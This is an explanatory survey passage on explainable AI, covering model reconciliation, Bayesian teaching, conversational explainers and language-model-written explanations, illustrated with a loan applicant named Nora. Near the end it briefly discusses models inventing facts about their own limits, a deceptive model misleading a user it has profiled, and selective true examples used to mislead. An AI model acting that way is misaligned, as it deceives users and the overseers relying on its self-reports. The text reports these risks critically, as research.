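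In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers told 12 participants to show that each route was correct and the best available, and most listed every difference between the maps. They told the other 10 to also use as little information as possible, and most gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently find such explanations, but here they mostly did so only when told to be brief. Many participants also added written comments, some comparing the route's cost with that of alternatives. Participants were less sure that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary.

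In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible or merely workable. Before answering, they could ask for an explanation. The program randomly gave them the minimally complete explanation, all the differences, or only the differences that concerned actions in the plan. A right judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, asking for an explanation lost 5, and passing did not change the score. Guessing would therefore gain points on average if the chance of being right was above 29%. To discourage it, the researchers announced a 400-point penalty for approving a route that could not work, though all the routes in the test were workable.

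Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. But "the best possible" was the right answer after every complete explanation of the robot's best route, so someone could have done well by always giving that answer, without reading the corrections. The explanations limited to actions in the plan provided a partial check, because on some maps they did not prove that the route was the best, and people mostly judged those routes correctly too. The study had no group that judged the routes without access to explanations, and it did not establish whether the short explanations worked better than the full list.

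A robot can also avoid explaining by doing what the user expects. The 2018 study included such routes, as well as compromises between the two approaches:

| Route | Average corrections needed | Average cost to the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the commander's old map | 0 | 16 |

Meeting expectations nearly tripled the cost, and people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their own map. Model reconciliation assumes that users can work out the best plan in their own model, but apparently these people either could not always do so or wanted reassurance.

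### When the user's model is unknown

The main objection to model reconciliation is that a system rarely has access to what its user believes. The 2018 study avoided this problem because the researchers themselves had given participants the old map. The 2017 paper also assumes that the system has the user's model, written in the same formal language as its own.

The shortest explanation is the most sensitive to mistakes in the program's model of the user. Suppose the Fetch program assumes that a user knows none of the three facts, but she already knows B. The program tells her only A, and with A and B she still thinks the robot's plan is impossible.

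In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) suggest **planning with uncertain models**. The system marks which of the user's possible beliefs it is unsure about and looks for an explanation that works whichever of them the user holds. With k uncertain beliefs there are 2ᵏ possible models, but the program needs to check only two: the most permissive, in which every uncertain point makes the goal easier to reach, and the strictest. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model, no better plan can exist in any of the others. If it also works in the strictest model, it works in all of them.

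If the system doesn't know whether a user knows B, telling her both A and C passes both checks, although she needs only one of them: A if she doesn't know B, or C if she does. The system could therefore ask her before explaining, as the book also proposes. But the question "Did you know that the robot has to lower its torso before moving?" would itself teach her B, so C would then be the right correction whatever she answered. An open question, such as "What do you think the robot must do before moving?", would avoid this.

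**Learning from feedback** does not need an explicit model of the user's beliefs. Designers show a group of people the robot's plans, along with various facts about the robot, and ask whether each step makes sense. They train a model to predict those answers, then search for the smallest set of facts a new user should need for every step to make sense. This method requires new users to resemble the people who were asked. It also relies on self-reports, which are a poor guide to comprehension.

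A system with no data about its users can assume that the user has a simpler, **abstract model**, which is the robot's own model with some facts removed. In the extreme case, the user's model is empty and every plan looks possible. The user asks why the robot did not follow some other plan, and the system restores enough facts to show why that plan fails. If she asks why Fetch did not just move, the system only has to mention the tucked arm. This approach suits users who know too little, but not those whose false beliefs rule out workable plans. Removing facts never makes a workable plan look impossible, so an abstract model cannot represent a commander who thinks an open path is blocked.

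### A robot that works from the user's question

A robot may not need a full model of the user's beliefs if she asks about what puzzles her. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a robotic arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that there is a cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it. A language model picks out the action and the object, then compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

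| What the system checks | Explanation if the check settles the matter |
| --- | --- |
| Is this kind of object in the robot's database? | If not, the robot does not know such objects |
| Is the action available now? | If so, the robot can do it after all |
| Has the robot located the object in the room? | If not, it has not detected the object |
| Is a missing precondition blocking the action? | If so, the explanation names it; if not, the robot has not learned the action |

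The robot, rather than the user, may be wrong. If it reports that a microwave is closed, the user can reply that the microwave is open, and the system changes its record. In the 2017 method, by contrast, only the robot makes corrections.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of missing preconditions, and it gave the right recovery advice 78% of the time. Many errors came from odd names in the robot's records, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on preconditions to 92%. A model that saw the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

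One of the researchers and a language model marked the answers, and the scores are the average of their marks. The same model had written the answers, though its marks agreed closely with the researcher's. Besch and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand the explanations. The design also depends on users noticing that something is wrong, but Nora never suspected that she had misread her table.

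### Choosing examples that change a belief

A system can also correct a user's belief by showing examples. **Bayesian teaching** picks the examples most likely to lead a simulated learner to the right belief. Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, point out that the teacher therefore has to work out first what the learner would conclude from each possible set of examples.

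Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the general formula, shown here as a sum over possible sets of examples:

P_T(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) P_T(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) P_T(D′)

Here D is a set of examples and Θ is the conclusion the user should reach. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that the modelled learner reaches that conclusion after seeing D. P_T(D) represents any preference the teacher has beforehand, such as for small sets. The sum covers every set D′ the teacher could show.

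Suppose the bank thinks Nora holds one of two beliefs about a minus sign in her table. The false belief is that her value is too low, so raising it will help. The true belief is that her value did worse than average, so she may need to raise or lower it. The bank gives the false belief a probability of 0.8 and the true one 0.2. It can show her what happens to her score when one input rises. If she holds the false belief, she thinks there is a 0.95 probability that the score will rise. If she holds the true one, she thinks the probability is 0.5.

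If the bank shows her that using more credit *lowers* her score, the probability that she holds the true belief becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

The same calculation for the other inputs, with no prior preference among the examples, gives:

| Example | Probability of the true belief afterwards (from 0.20) | Chance that the teacher picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
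| More on-time payments raise the score | 0.12 | 12% |
| A longer time since the last application raises the score | 0.12 | 12% |
| More credit used lowers the score | 0.71 | 75% |

All three examples are accurate, but the first two make Nora's misunderstanding worse. An accurate example can be useless if it fits the user's false belief better than the truth.

*Showing versus Doing* illustrates the point with even numbers. The sets {2, 18, 202} and {2, 2, 2} are equally likely if someone draws even numbers at random with replacement, but a learner who sees the second will probably think the concept is "the number 2". That version of the formula raises the learner's probability to a power α. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher picks the best example more consistently. With α = 4, the bank would show Nora the credit example more than 99% of the time.

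*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* describes a further refinement by Shafto and colleagues, in which the learner also considers that a helpful teacher chose the examples. If Nora knew that the bank picked the credit example to correct her, she could infer more from it than from the same fact in a random list.

### Users who expect the AI to agree with them

To choose examples, the teacher needs some idea of what users believe before they see any explanation. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) tested whether people expect an AI to decide as they would themselves.

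Researchers showed people 89 photographs, each with one correct and one incorrect label, and asked which label an image-recognition network had chosen. The network had chosen the correct label for only 30 of the photographs, because the researchers had selected many of its mistakes. The 41 people who saw no explanation guessed 73% of the time that the network had chosen the correct label. They found the photographs easy to label and seem to have assumed that they were easy for the network too.

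Another 46 people also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the network. Yang and colleagues propose that people compare such a map with the parts they would have highlighted themselves. In their model, the probability that a user expects a given label is proportional to

P(label) × exp[−λ(1 − s)]

where P(label) is the user's expectation without the map, s is the similarity between the map and what people would highlight for that label, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. To measure s, the researchers had other participants mark the important regions for each label.

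In one trial the labels were "toaster" and "quill". Suppose a user gives "toaster" a 70% chance, and the network's map has a similarity of 0.2 to what she would highlight for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. With λ = 3, her expectation of "quill" rises from 30% to 72%. (These figures are illustrative, but people in the experiment did change their minds in that direction, and the network had indeed chosen "quill".)

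The maps made people's predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted less accurately with the map than without it. The model's forecasts of people's accuracy on each photograph correlated at 0.86 with the actual results. Some of that agreement comes from starting with the answers of people who saw no map, but including the maps made the forecasts significantly better. For now, people must mark up every picture before the model can be used.

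An earlier and larger experiment shows a drawback this correction can have. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested 631 people on 150 photographs, 100 of which the network had mislabelled. One group saw no explanation, and another saw saliency maps along with four examples chosen by Bayesian teaching.

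| Correct predictions | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the network making many mistakes. At these rates, explanations would make people's predictions less accurate for any network that was right more than about 64% of the time. For a model that was right 73% of the time, like the bank's, the share of correct predictions would fall from about 71% to 69%. That could still be worthwhile if missing an error does more harm than doubting a correct answer.

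Saliency maps, not the examples, helped people spot errors across all the groups in the experiment. Examples that the method rated as helpful improved predictions more than a random mix of better and worse examples did, but only when the network was right.

Folke and colleagues applied the same approach to X-rays. Seven trainee radiologists and a medical student predicted whether an AI would diagnose a collapsed lung, and were right on six of eight cases on average. Half the AI's diagnoses were wrong, so someone who always diagnosed correctly and expected the AI to agree would have scored four. But before predicting, participants saw a map of the probabilities from which the AI had calculated its diagnosis, so they may have read the answer from the map without learning anything from the examples. The study also had no comparison group that made predictions without explanations.

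### What each method assumes about the user

Both methods need a user model, but they put different things in it.

| | Model reconciliation | Bayesian teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User's beliefs | A definite set of facts, in the basic version | Several possible beliefs, each with a probability |
| What the user receives | Statements that correct those facts | Examples that favour the right belief |
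| How the user responds | Accepts each correction and finds the best plan | Weighs each example against earlier beliefs |
| What the system must supply | An explicit model of actions and goals | Outputs to use as examples, and a simulated learner |

Model reconciliation treats users as believing whatever they are told. If the program tells a user that Fetch must tuck its arm, her model is assumed to change at once, even if she has watched other robots drive around with their arms out. Bayesian teaching allows for a user who remains unconvinced, as Nora might with her probability of 0.71, but it covers only a fixed list of possible beliefs. If Nora thought that minus signs marked inputs the bank had ignored, neither of the bank's two hypotheses would describe her belief.

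Bayesian teaching is less sensitive to some other errors. With only two possible beliefs, the starting probabilities the bank gives them don't change which example is best, because that depends only on how much better the true belief predicts what Nora sees. The starting probabilities do affect how many examples she will need, and with three or more beliefs they can also change which example is best.

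The simulated learner is a larger weakness. In the 2021 photograph experiment, Yang and colleagues simulated the learner with a version of the network they were explaining, reasoning that it labels pictures much as people do. Such a learner may make the same mistakes as the network, which could help explain why examples that helped it did not help people predict those mistakes.

Bayesian teaching is easier for Nora's bank to apply, because a neural network produces outputs but has no list of preconditions to compare with her beliefs. A bank could also use either method to mislead her. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could deceive people if its corrections did not have to match its own model. With Bayesian teaching, the bank could mislead her without saying anything false, by showing her only the example about on-time payments.

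## Detecting and repairing misunderstanding in dialogue

Suppose Nora looks at her feature importance table and asks the bank's chatbot, "How much more of my credit should I use to reach 50?" She is asking for a number, but her question also shows that she still thinks the minus sign beside credit used means she uses too little.

Other questions reveal less about what the user believes. If Nora had asked, "What would happen if I used more credit?", she might hold the same false belief, or she might have noticed that the table doesn't show this. A system could treat each question as uncertain evidence of what the user believes, much as knowledge tracing treats a test answer as uncertain evidence of what a student knows.

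Xuan and colleagues use a simpler rule in *Explanation Navigator*. When a user asks for something the on-screen explanation cannot provide, their system treats the question as a sign of a possible misreading and explains the limit. This may prevent a serious mistake, and it takes only a few seconds from users who already knew about the limit.

### From a question to a calculation

Earlier conversational explainers mostly treat a question as a request for information. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known example. A language model translates the user's question into a short program built from 24 operations, such as selecting a group of people, changing an input or finding a counterfactual. TalkToModel then runs the program on the model the user wants to understand and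 reports the result in words.

In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by 10. The program selects those patients and collects the model's predictions before and after adding 10 to each index. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks which inputs matter most "for these people", the program uses the same group of patients.

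The software can translate a user's question into a program that runs but answers a different question. It prevents programs that will not run by excluding, at each step, any word the programming language does not allow there. The best translation model produced exactly the right program for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, but for only 24% to 51% of those that needed a combination of operations missing from the training examples. Slack and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards, so current ones would probably do much better.

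Health workers and machine learning graduate students also compared TalkToModel with a dashboard. Among the health workers, 82% found TalkToModel easier and 73% said they would be more likely to use it. Among the students, 85% found it easier but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it. The test questions covered facts that either tool could supply, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, and did not test whether people read too much into the answers.

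The interviews by Xuan and colleagues suggest that this problem remains. After using the dashboard, the nine interviewees talked to a chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation, much as TalkToModel does. They found the information they needed more easily, but often kept their mistaken beliefs. One assumed that the inputs in a counterfactual must be the most important ones, and still thought so after reading a feature importance explanation. Another saw the same kind of explanation but still preferred to rank inputs from the ICE curves, because the curves also showed the effect of changing an input.

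The chatbot had given these people the right information without telling them what was wrong with their own method, so they had little reason to abandon it. Research on learning has similarly found that texts that state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct alternative can change beliefs more effectively than texts that give only the correct information. Xuan and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Patrick Rich and colleagues, in which people revised their misconceptions more successfully when they were given an explanation as well as told they were wrong.

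### What the Explanation Navigator does

The Explanation Navigator applies this research in four steps. With Nora's question, they would work like this:

1. **Detect what she wants to know.** A language model works out that Nora wants to know how changing her credit use would affect her score.
2. **Check the current explanation.** The language model compares this need with a stored description of feature importance, which covers its purpose, how the software produces it and which conclusions it cannot support.
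3. **Explain the limit.** The system tells Nora that the −11 compares her present credit use with other people's, and does not show what would happen if she used more or less.
4. **Offer an explanation that can answer.** The system shows her the ICE curve for credit used, and explains that this curve does show the effect of a change. Her score would rise to 50 if she cut her use to 30%.

The table stays on the screen beside the curve so Nora can compare them. If the table had answered her question, the system would have skipped the last two steps. The system mentions only the limit relevant to her question.

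Ordinary code calculates the scores and curves, so the language model does not have to invent numbers, but the text it writes around them could still be wrong. The system also relies on stored descriptions that the researchers have to prepare for each explanation method. They included the misreadings they had found in their interviews, but the system may miss a misreading that nobody has recorded. Like the wheelchair robot's system, it cannot help a user who never asks.

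### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator system online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Each person saw either feature importance or ICE explanations. One group received only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. A second group could also question a version of the system that explained limits but offered no further explanation. A third group used the full Navigator.

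All participants first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
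| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

With ICE, the full Navigator also raised scores on the answerable questions by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. People had therefore learned something they could apply to new applicants without help, since merely becoming more willing to choose "cannot tell" would have lowered those scores. Even so, people who had used the Navigator missed 34% of the unanswerable questions about feature importance and 39% of those about ICE, a little under half the error rate of people who saw only the explanation.

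The paper's overall scores for feature importance are 49.3% with the explanation alone and 76.0% with the Navigator. These are four or five points higher than the separate figures imply, but the gain is about 27 points either way.

Some of that gain may come from working longer on the task. People who saw only the explanation took 10.1 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 for the group that learned about limits and 16.2 for the Navigator group. But time can hardly explain the difference between the two chatbot groups. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing an explanation that *can* answer the question makes the limits of the first one clearer by contrast. They did not include a group that received the second explanation without hearing about the limit, so their only evidence that both parts are necessary comes from the interviews, in which nine people used a chatbot of that kind.

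The experiment also does not show whether the chatbot repaired misunderstandings or prevented them, because nobody took a test before talking to it. Most test questions covered the same kinds of information as the interviews, which had supplied the misreadings in the system's stored descriptions, so it is less clear how well the Navigator would handle a new kind of mistake.

People in the chatbot groups asked about 12 questions each. A language model classified 77.5% of these as questions the on-screen explanation could not answer. This classification is rough, but it suggests that a single explanation rarely covers what people want to know. However, these participants had to ask questions, while a bank's customers could close the page instead.

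People understood the explanations much better after using the Navigator, but did not find them significantly easier to understand. With feature importance, being told only about the explanation's limits made it seem less detailed, but using the full Navigator did not. People also rated the full Navigator more useful than the version that explained only limits. A bank that warned customers about an explanation's limits without offering answers might therefore improve their comprehension but still disappoint them.

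### Choosing a second explanation

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose criteria for pairing explanations. The second should add something new and repeat little of the first. It can describe the model at a different level, such as all applicants instead of one, but the two explanations must have enough in common for a user to connect them. The paper expresses part of this as

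IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where X is the explanation that the user has already seen and Y is the possible addition. H(Y) is the amount of information in Y that a user can take in, I(X; Y) is the amount that Y shares with X, and IG is the new information.

The paper suggests measuring H by features such as an explanation's length or the number of inputs it covers, but gives no standard formula. A crude alternative is to count how many of an applicant's four questions each explanation can answer. Feature importance answers two, ICE answers the other two, and a counterfactual answers one (how to reach 50). For Nora, who has the feature importance table, ICE curves would add two answers and a counterfactual would add one.

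The counterfactual would still help her if she already had the curves, because the gains from separate curves may not add up. But this count would give it no value, because the curves can also show how to reach 50. The example shows how much the result depends on what the designer treats as information.

In the paper's example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. Feature importance shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may think that lowering cholesterol alone is enough. A counterfactual shows that lower blood pressure and more exercise would reduce the predicted risk, so the patient may think those two inputs matter most. If the patient sees both explanations, each corrects the mistake the other may cause.

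This will work only if users notice the correction, and the interviewees who used the dashboard often did not. The criteria can also conflict. Xuan and colleagues recommend combining general and individual explanations but reject pairing a counterfactual with a general ranking of inputs, because users may struggle to connect the two. They had not yet tested the pairs on users.

### Agents that adjust while they explain

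The Explanation Navigator responds to each question but does not plan a whole explanation around a user's progress. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) introduces an agent that plans the whole explanation and revises its plan as the user responds. In a later version, *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025), the agent teaches Quarto, a board game in which players choose each other's next piece.

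The agent stores the game's rules as separate facts and estimates how well the user has understood each one. Users can click a smiley to show whether they follow, or type a question. Positive feedback raises the estimate for the latest fact and negative feedback lowers it. The agent also uses feedback and typing behaviour to estimate the user's mental load, attentiveness, willingness to speak up and expertise in board games. It then decides whether to introduce a new fact, explain an earlier one further or answer a question.

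It also chooses how to present each fact. Let E be the user's estimated expertise, from 0 to 1, and c the complexity of the fact, from 1 to 3. The agent expects these levels of understanding:

- after a plain statement: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5E/c)
- after a comparison with another game: 0.5 × (1 + E²/c)

The comparison gets the higher value when the user's expertise (E) is above 0.5. For a simple fact (c = 1) and an expertise of 0.8, the formulas give 0.82 for a comparison and 0.70 for a statement. At an expertise of 0.2, they give 0.52 for a comparison and 0.55 for a statement. The agent would therefore tell a beginner that the opponent picks the next piece, and tell an experienced player that this differs from chess. The formulas reflect the researchers' assumption that comparisons help experts and confuse beginners.

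Robrecht and colleagues first tested the agent on simulated users named after Harry Potter characters, with 140 conversations for each.

| Simulated user | Turns without feedback | Share of feedback that was positive | Average length of explanation, in turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 30% | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 482 |

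The agent mostly gave the simulated users Hermione and Ron new facts, and spent more time going over old ones with Harry and Neville. It clearly adapts to feedback, but these users gave feedback at random, with fixed probabilities, and had no understanding to improve. The agent treats frequent positive feedback as a sign of expertise, so a real person who clicked on the happy face out of politeness would get a short explanation with many comparisons to chess.

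*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) reports an online study with real users that compared the agent with one that did not adapt and one that adapted only to users' knowledge. The study found that adaptation improved understanding, which is more direct evidence that adjusting an explanation as it goes along can help. But the designers could list every rule of Quarto in advance, which nobody could do for the bank's neural network.

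### Telling a language model to check understanding

A language model can discuss a subject without a prepared list of facts. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver et al., 2025) tested whether instructions alone could make such a model build an explanation jointly with its user. The 277 participants had up to 15 minutes to learn about Quarto, black holes or sleep from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. For one group, the model was instructed only to act as an explainer. For the other, it was also instructed to ask questions to find gaps in the user's knowledge, and to adjust its explanations to what it found.

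| | Basic instructions | Detailed instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension test | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Test of applying the knowledge | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| Rating of the model's joint explaining (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Messages sent by each user | 8.2 | 9.3 |

With detailed instructions, the model tested users' knowledge more often, and users contributed more explanations of their own. Users rated the model higher for this, but they did not score significantly better on either test. Those who explained more tended to score higher on comprehension, but the correlation was weak (0.16) and may exist because people who understand a subject have more to explain.

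The model seems to have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. In 14 of the conversations with detailed instructions, users indicated that they had not understood. On one measure of readability, the model's explanations then became 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. Fourteen conversations are too few for firm conclusions, and a worked example might help a confused player more than simpler wording would, even if it used longer sentences.

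Fichtel and colleagues also found more very high and very low scores with the detailed instructions, and suggest that this style helps some users but not others. The difference in spread was small (a standard deviation of 16.6 points, compared with 15.6) and could easily be due to chance. Both groups had a conversation, so the study did not test whether either kind of conversation was better than reading a page of text. Newer models may adapt better than Llama 3.1.

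### Models that teach users about themselves

In all these systems, the conversation is about something other than the language model. Kim and colleagues propose that a language model should also teach people about itself, an approach they call **agentic interpretability**. The model would take the initiative over several turns, track what the user knows and use this to help the user understand the model better. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings.

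The best argument for the proposal is that it could help people learn things that only AI systems know. Researchers have already taught grandmasters chess concepts found in AlphaZero, a game-playing AI system. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone and help where needed. A fixed explanation could not do this, because the best next puzzle depends on how the player handled the last one. As models learn more that people don't know, such teaching could keep human understanding from falling further behind.

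The proposal also has a clear measure of success, which is whether the user gets better at predicting some property f(x, y) of new inputs x and the model's outputs y. One such property is whether the model would consider y a good answer. For a chess concept that is hard to test this way, researchers could check whether the player's rating improves.

Zhu, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, object that the result would depend on the course of the conversation, including the user's questions, so two people could come away with different accounts of the same model. Researchers would also find it hard to repeat a conversation or work out which part of it had helped. Kim and colleagues anticipate some of these problems and suggest that the model write a summary at the end, which users could check and share. A summary would record what one user was told, but it would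 not ensure that the next user was told the same. Such differences matter little to a chess player, but a bank could hardly defend giving two applicants with identical records different reasons for the same refusal.

The more serious objection is that a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence of this in language models' written reasoning, and warn that a model may also invent facts about its own limitations. Tailoring a false explanation to each user could make it more convincing.

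Kim and colleagues write that models "do not know why they behave as they do", and compare them to native speakers, who can produce fluent sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the user and the model investigate together. The user tries a new input, the model responds, and both use the response to revise their ideas. The user can then check the model's theories about itself against its responses. Prediction tests add another check, but they can expose a false account only if it leads to wrong predictions on the cases tested.

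The approach also needs a cooperative model. A deceptive one could use what it knew about the user to mislead her, and Kim and colleagues accept that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They suggest combining this approach with inspective methods in "open-model surgery", in which researchers change part of a model's internal workings while asking it to explain the effects. A lying model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers had made themselves. They present this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

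## Language models that rewrite explanations for different readers

A language model can also adapt an explanation before the reader asks anything. A method such as SHAP calculates the numbers, and the language model turns them into text for a specified audience. Nora's bank could use one table of these numbers to produce a letter for her, a note for the loan officer and a report for the developer within seconds.

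### From numbers to text

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes the usual design, in which software gives the language model the type of AI system, a ranked list of the most important inputs, the direction in which each one pushed the prediction, and scores for the explanation's fidelity and stability. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a software package, also lets developers add readable names and descriptions for the inputs, along with other background.

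Each step can lose information or add some that was never there. This is how it might go for Nora:

| Step | Result | What is lost | What is added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP scores the inputs | Six contributions that take her from 55 to 38 | The effect of changing an input | Nothing |
| Software keeps the top three | Credit used −11, on-time payments −6, last application −4 | The average of 55 and both positive contributions | Nothing |
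| A language model writes a paragraph | "Your high credit use suggests financial strain. Paying down your balance would help." | The comparison with other applicants | A reason and some advice |
| The model simplifies it for a beginner | "You were refused because you use too much of your card." | Every other input | A single cause |

The second step already misleads anyone who checks the arithmetic, because the three remaining contributions add up to −21, but Nora was only 17 points below the average.

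The advice in the third step happens to be right, since Nora's ICE curve shows that using less credit would raise her score. But the language model did not have the curve, and guessed from a minus sign and general knowledge of lending. The same kind of guess could turn the +3 for her five loans into "a longer borrowing record helps you", which may be false. Both sentences would read equally well, so Nora could not tell which one was right. The language model also made up the "financial strain", which is not one of the network's six inputs.

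Giving the language model the average and a list of what SHAP cannot show would help, but the model might still leave them out when it shortens the text. A version for beginners tends to look like "You use too much of your card," which mentions neither.

### Half the explanations at the wrong level

The pipeline also depends on a language model being able to write for a given audience. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-WHY* with 13,392 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. GPT-4 generated about 30,000 candidate questions from 50 human-written examples, and the researchers removed duplicates, invalid questions and very specialised ones. They then had four language models answer each question for adults with an elementary school, high school or graduate education.

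In the first of two human studies, three people read each of GPT-4's answers to 400 of the questions and judged which level it suited, without knowing the intended level. The majority judgment matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most of the answers seemed to be for high school readers, whatever the intended level.

For 40 questions, the researchers also collected answers from the web, taking graduate-level ones from research papers and elementary ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These answers matched their intended level 79% of the time. Joshi and colleagues call them the work of lay people because nobody involved was an expert in the subjects, but the researchers chose the answers themselves, knowing what each level was supposed to look like. They had also told GPT-4 to leave out ornamental wording,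 after it kept adding phrases such as "playing in the park" for elementary readers. That was a sensible way to test content instead of style, but it removed clues that might have raised GPT-4's score.

The second study asked readers about their own needs. An answer counted as informative if it introduced a concept the reader didn't know and connected it to something they already knew. A reader who learned nothing new got the answer for the next level up, and one who couldn't connect the new concept to what they knew got the answer for the next level down. On average, readers found GPT-4's answers about 20% less suited to their needs than the collected ones. The gap was widest for people with graduate degrees. For physics graduates, only 19% of questions had a GPT-4 answer that was both informative and written for their level.

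This comparison should have favoured GPT-4, because the researchers used only answers that people in the first study had placed at the right level. The comparison still relied on readers' own reports instead of a comprehension test.

### What a readability score measures

People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers often use a formula. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) surveyed research on plain-language summaries and found that the most popular measure was the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which converts sentence length and word length into a US school grade. It is a relative of the Flesch reading-ease score, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

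206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. By the usual interpretation, 60 to 70 is plain English, 50 to 60 suits the last years of high school, and 30 to 50 suits college students. Most passages score between 0 and 100, but single sentences can fall outside that range. Here are two that the bank might send Nora:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score |
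| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Your credit utilisation contributed negatively to your score." | 8 | 19 | 206.8 − 8.1 − 200.9 = −2.2 |
| "To raise your score, use more of your credit." | 9 | 10 | 206.8 − 9.1 − 94.0 = 103.7 |

The first sentence is true, but the second is the mistake that would put Nora further into debt. Changing "more" to "less" would make the second sentence good advice without changing its score of 103.7. The formula counts syllables, so it does not measure whether a sentence is true, whether the reader knows what a credit limit is, or what she will conclude. Some changes even raise the score while making the text harder to follow. Splitting a sentence at "because" raises the score by shortening the sentence, but the reader then has to work out that one half explains the other.

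The score does say something about how difficult a text looks. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, it was one of three automatic measures that correlated significantly with the level people assigned to an answer. These are the average scores for all the models they tested:

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |
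| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 | 30.9 |

GPT-4's scores move in the right direction, but by this measure its answers for people who left school at about age ten suit readers about to finish high school. The scores also varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of around 14 points at each level. If they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen elementary answer would score as harder than a randomly chosen graduate answer to another question about one time in six.

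Asking a language model for brevity does not make its writing easier to read. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of research papers and found that those written by language models scored as harder to read than both those written by human researchers and the original abstracts.

### Newer models

The two human studies used GPT-4, an old model, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a current one. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (Panigrahi and August, 2026) is the closest test from 2026, but it used automatic measures. Panigrahi and August had GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning) answer 98 scientific questions, writing five versions of each answer for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They consider Flesch-Kincaid scores unreliable, so they mainly measured the number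 of unfamiliar words, the number of separate facts and the total length, all of which should increase as the intended reader becomes more expert.

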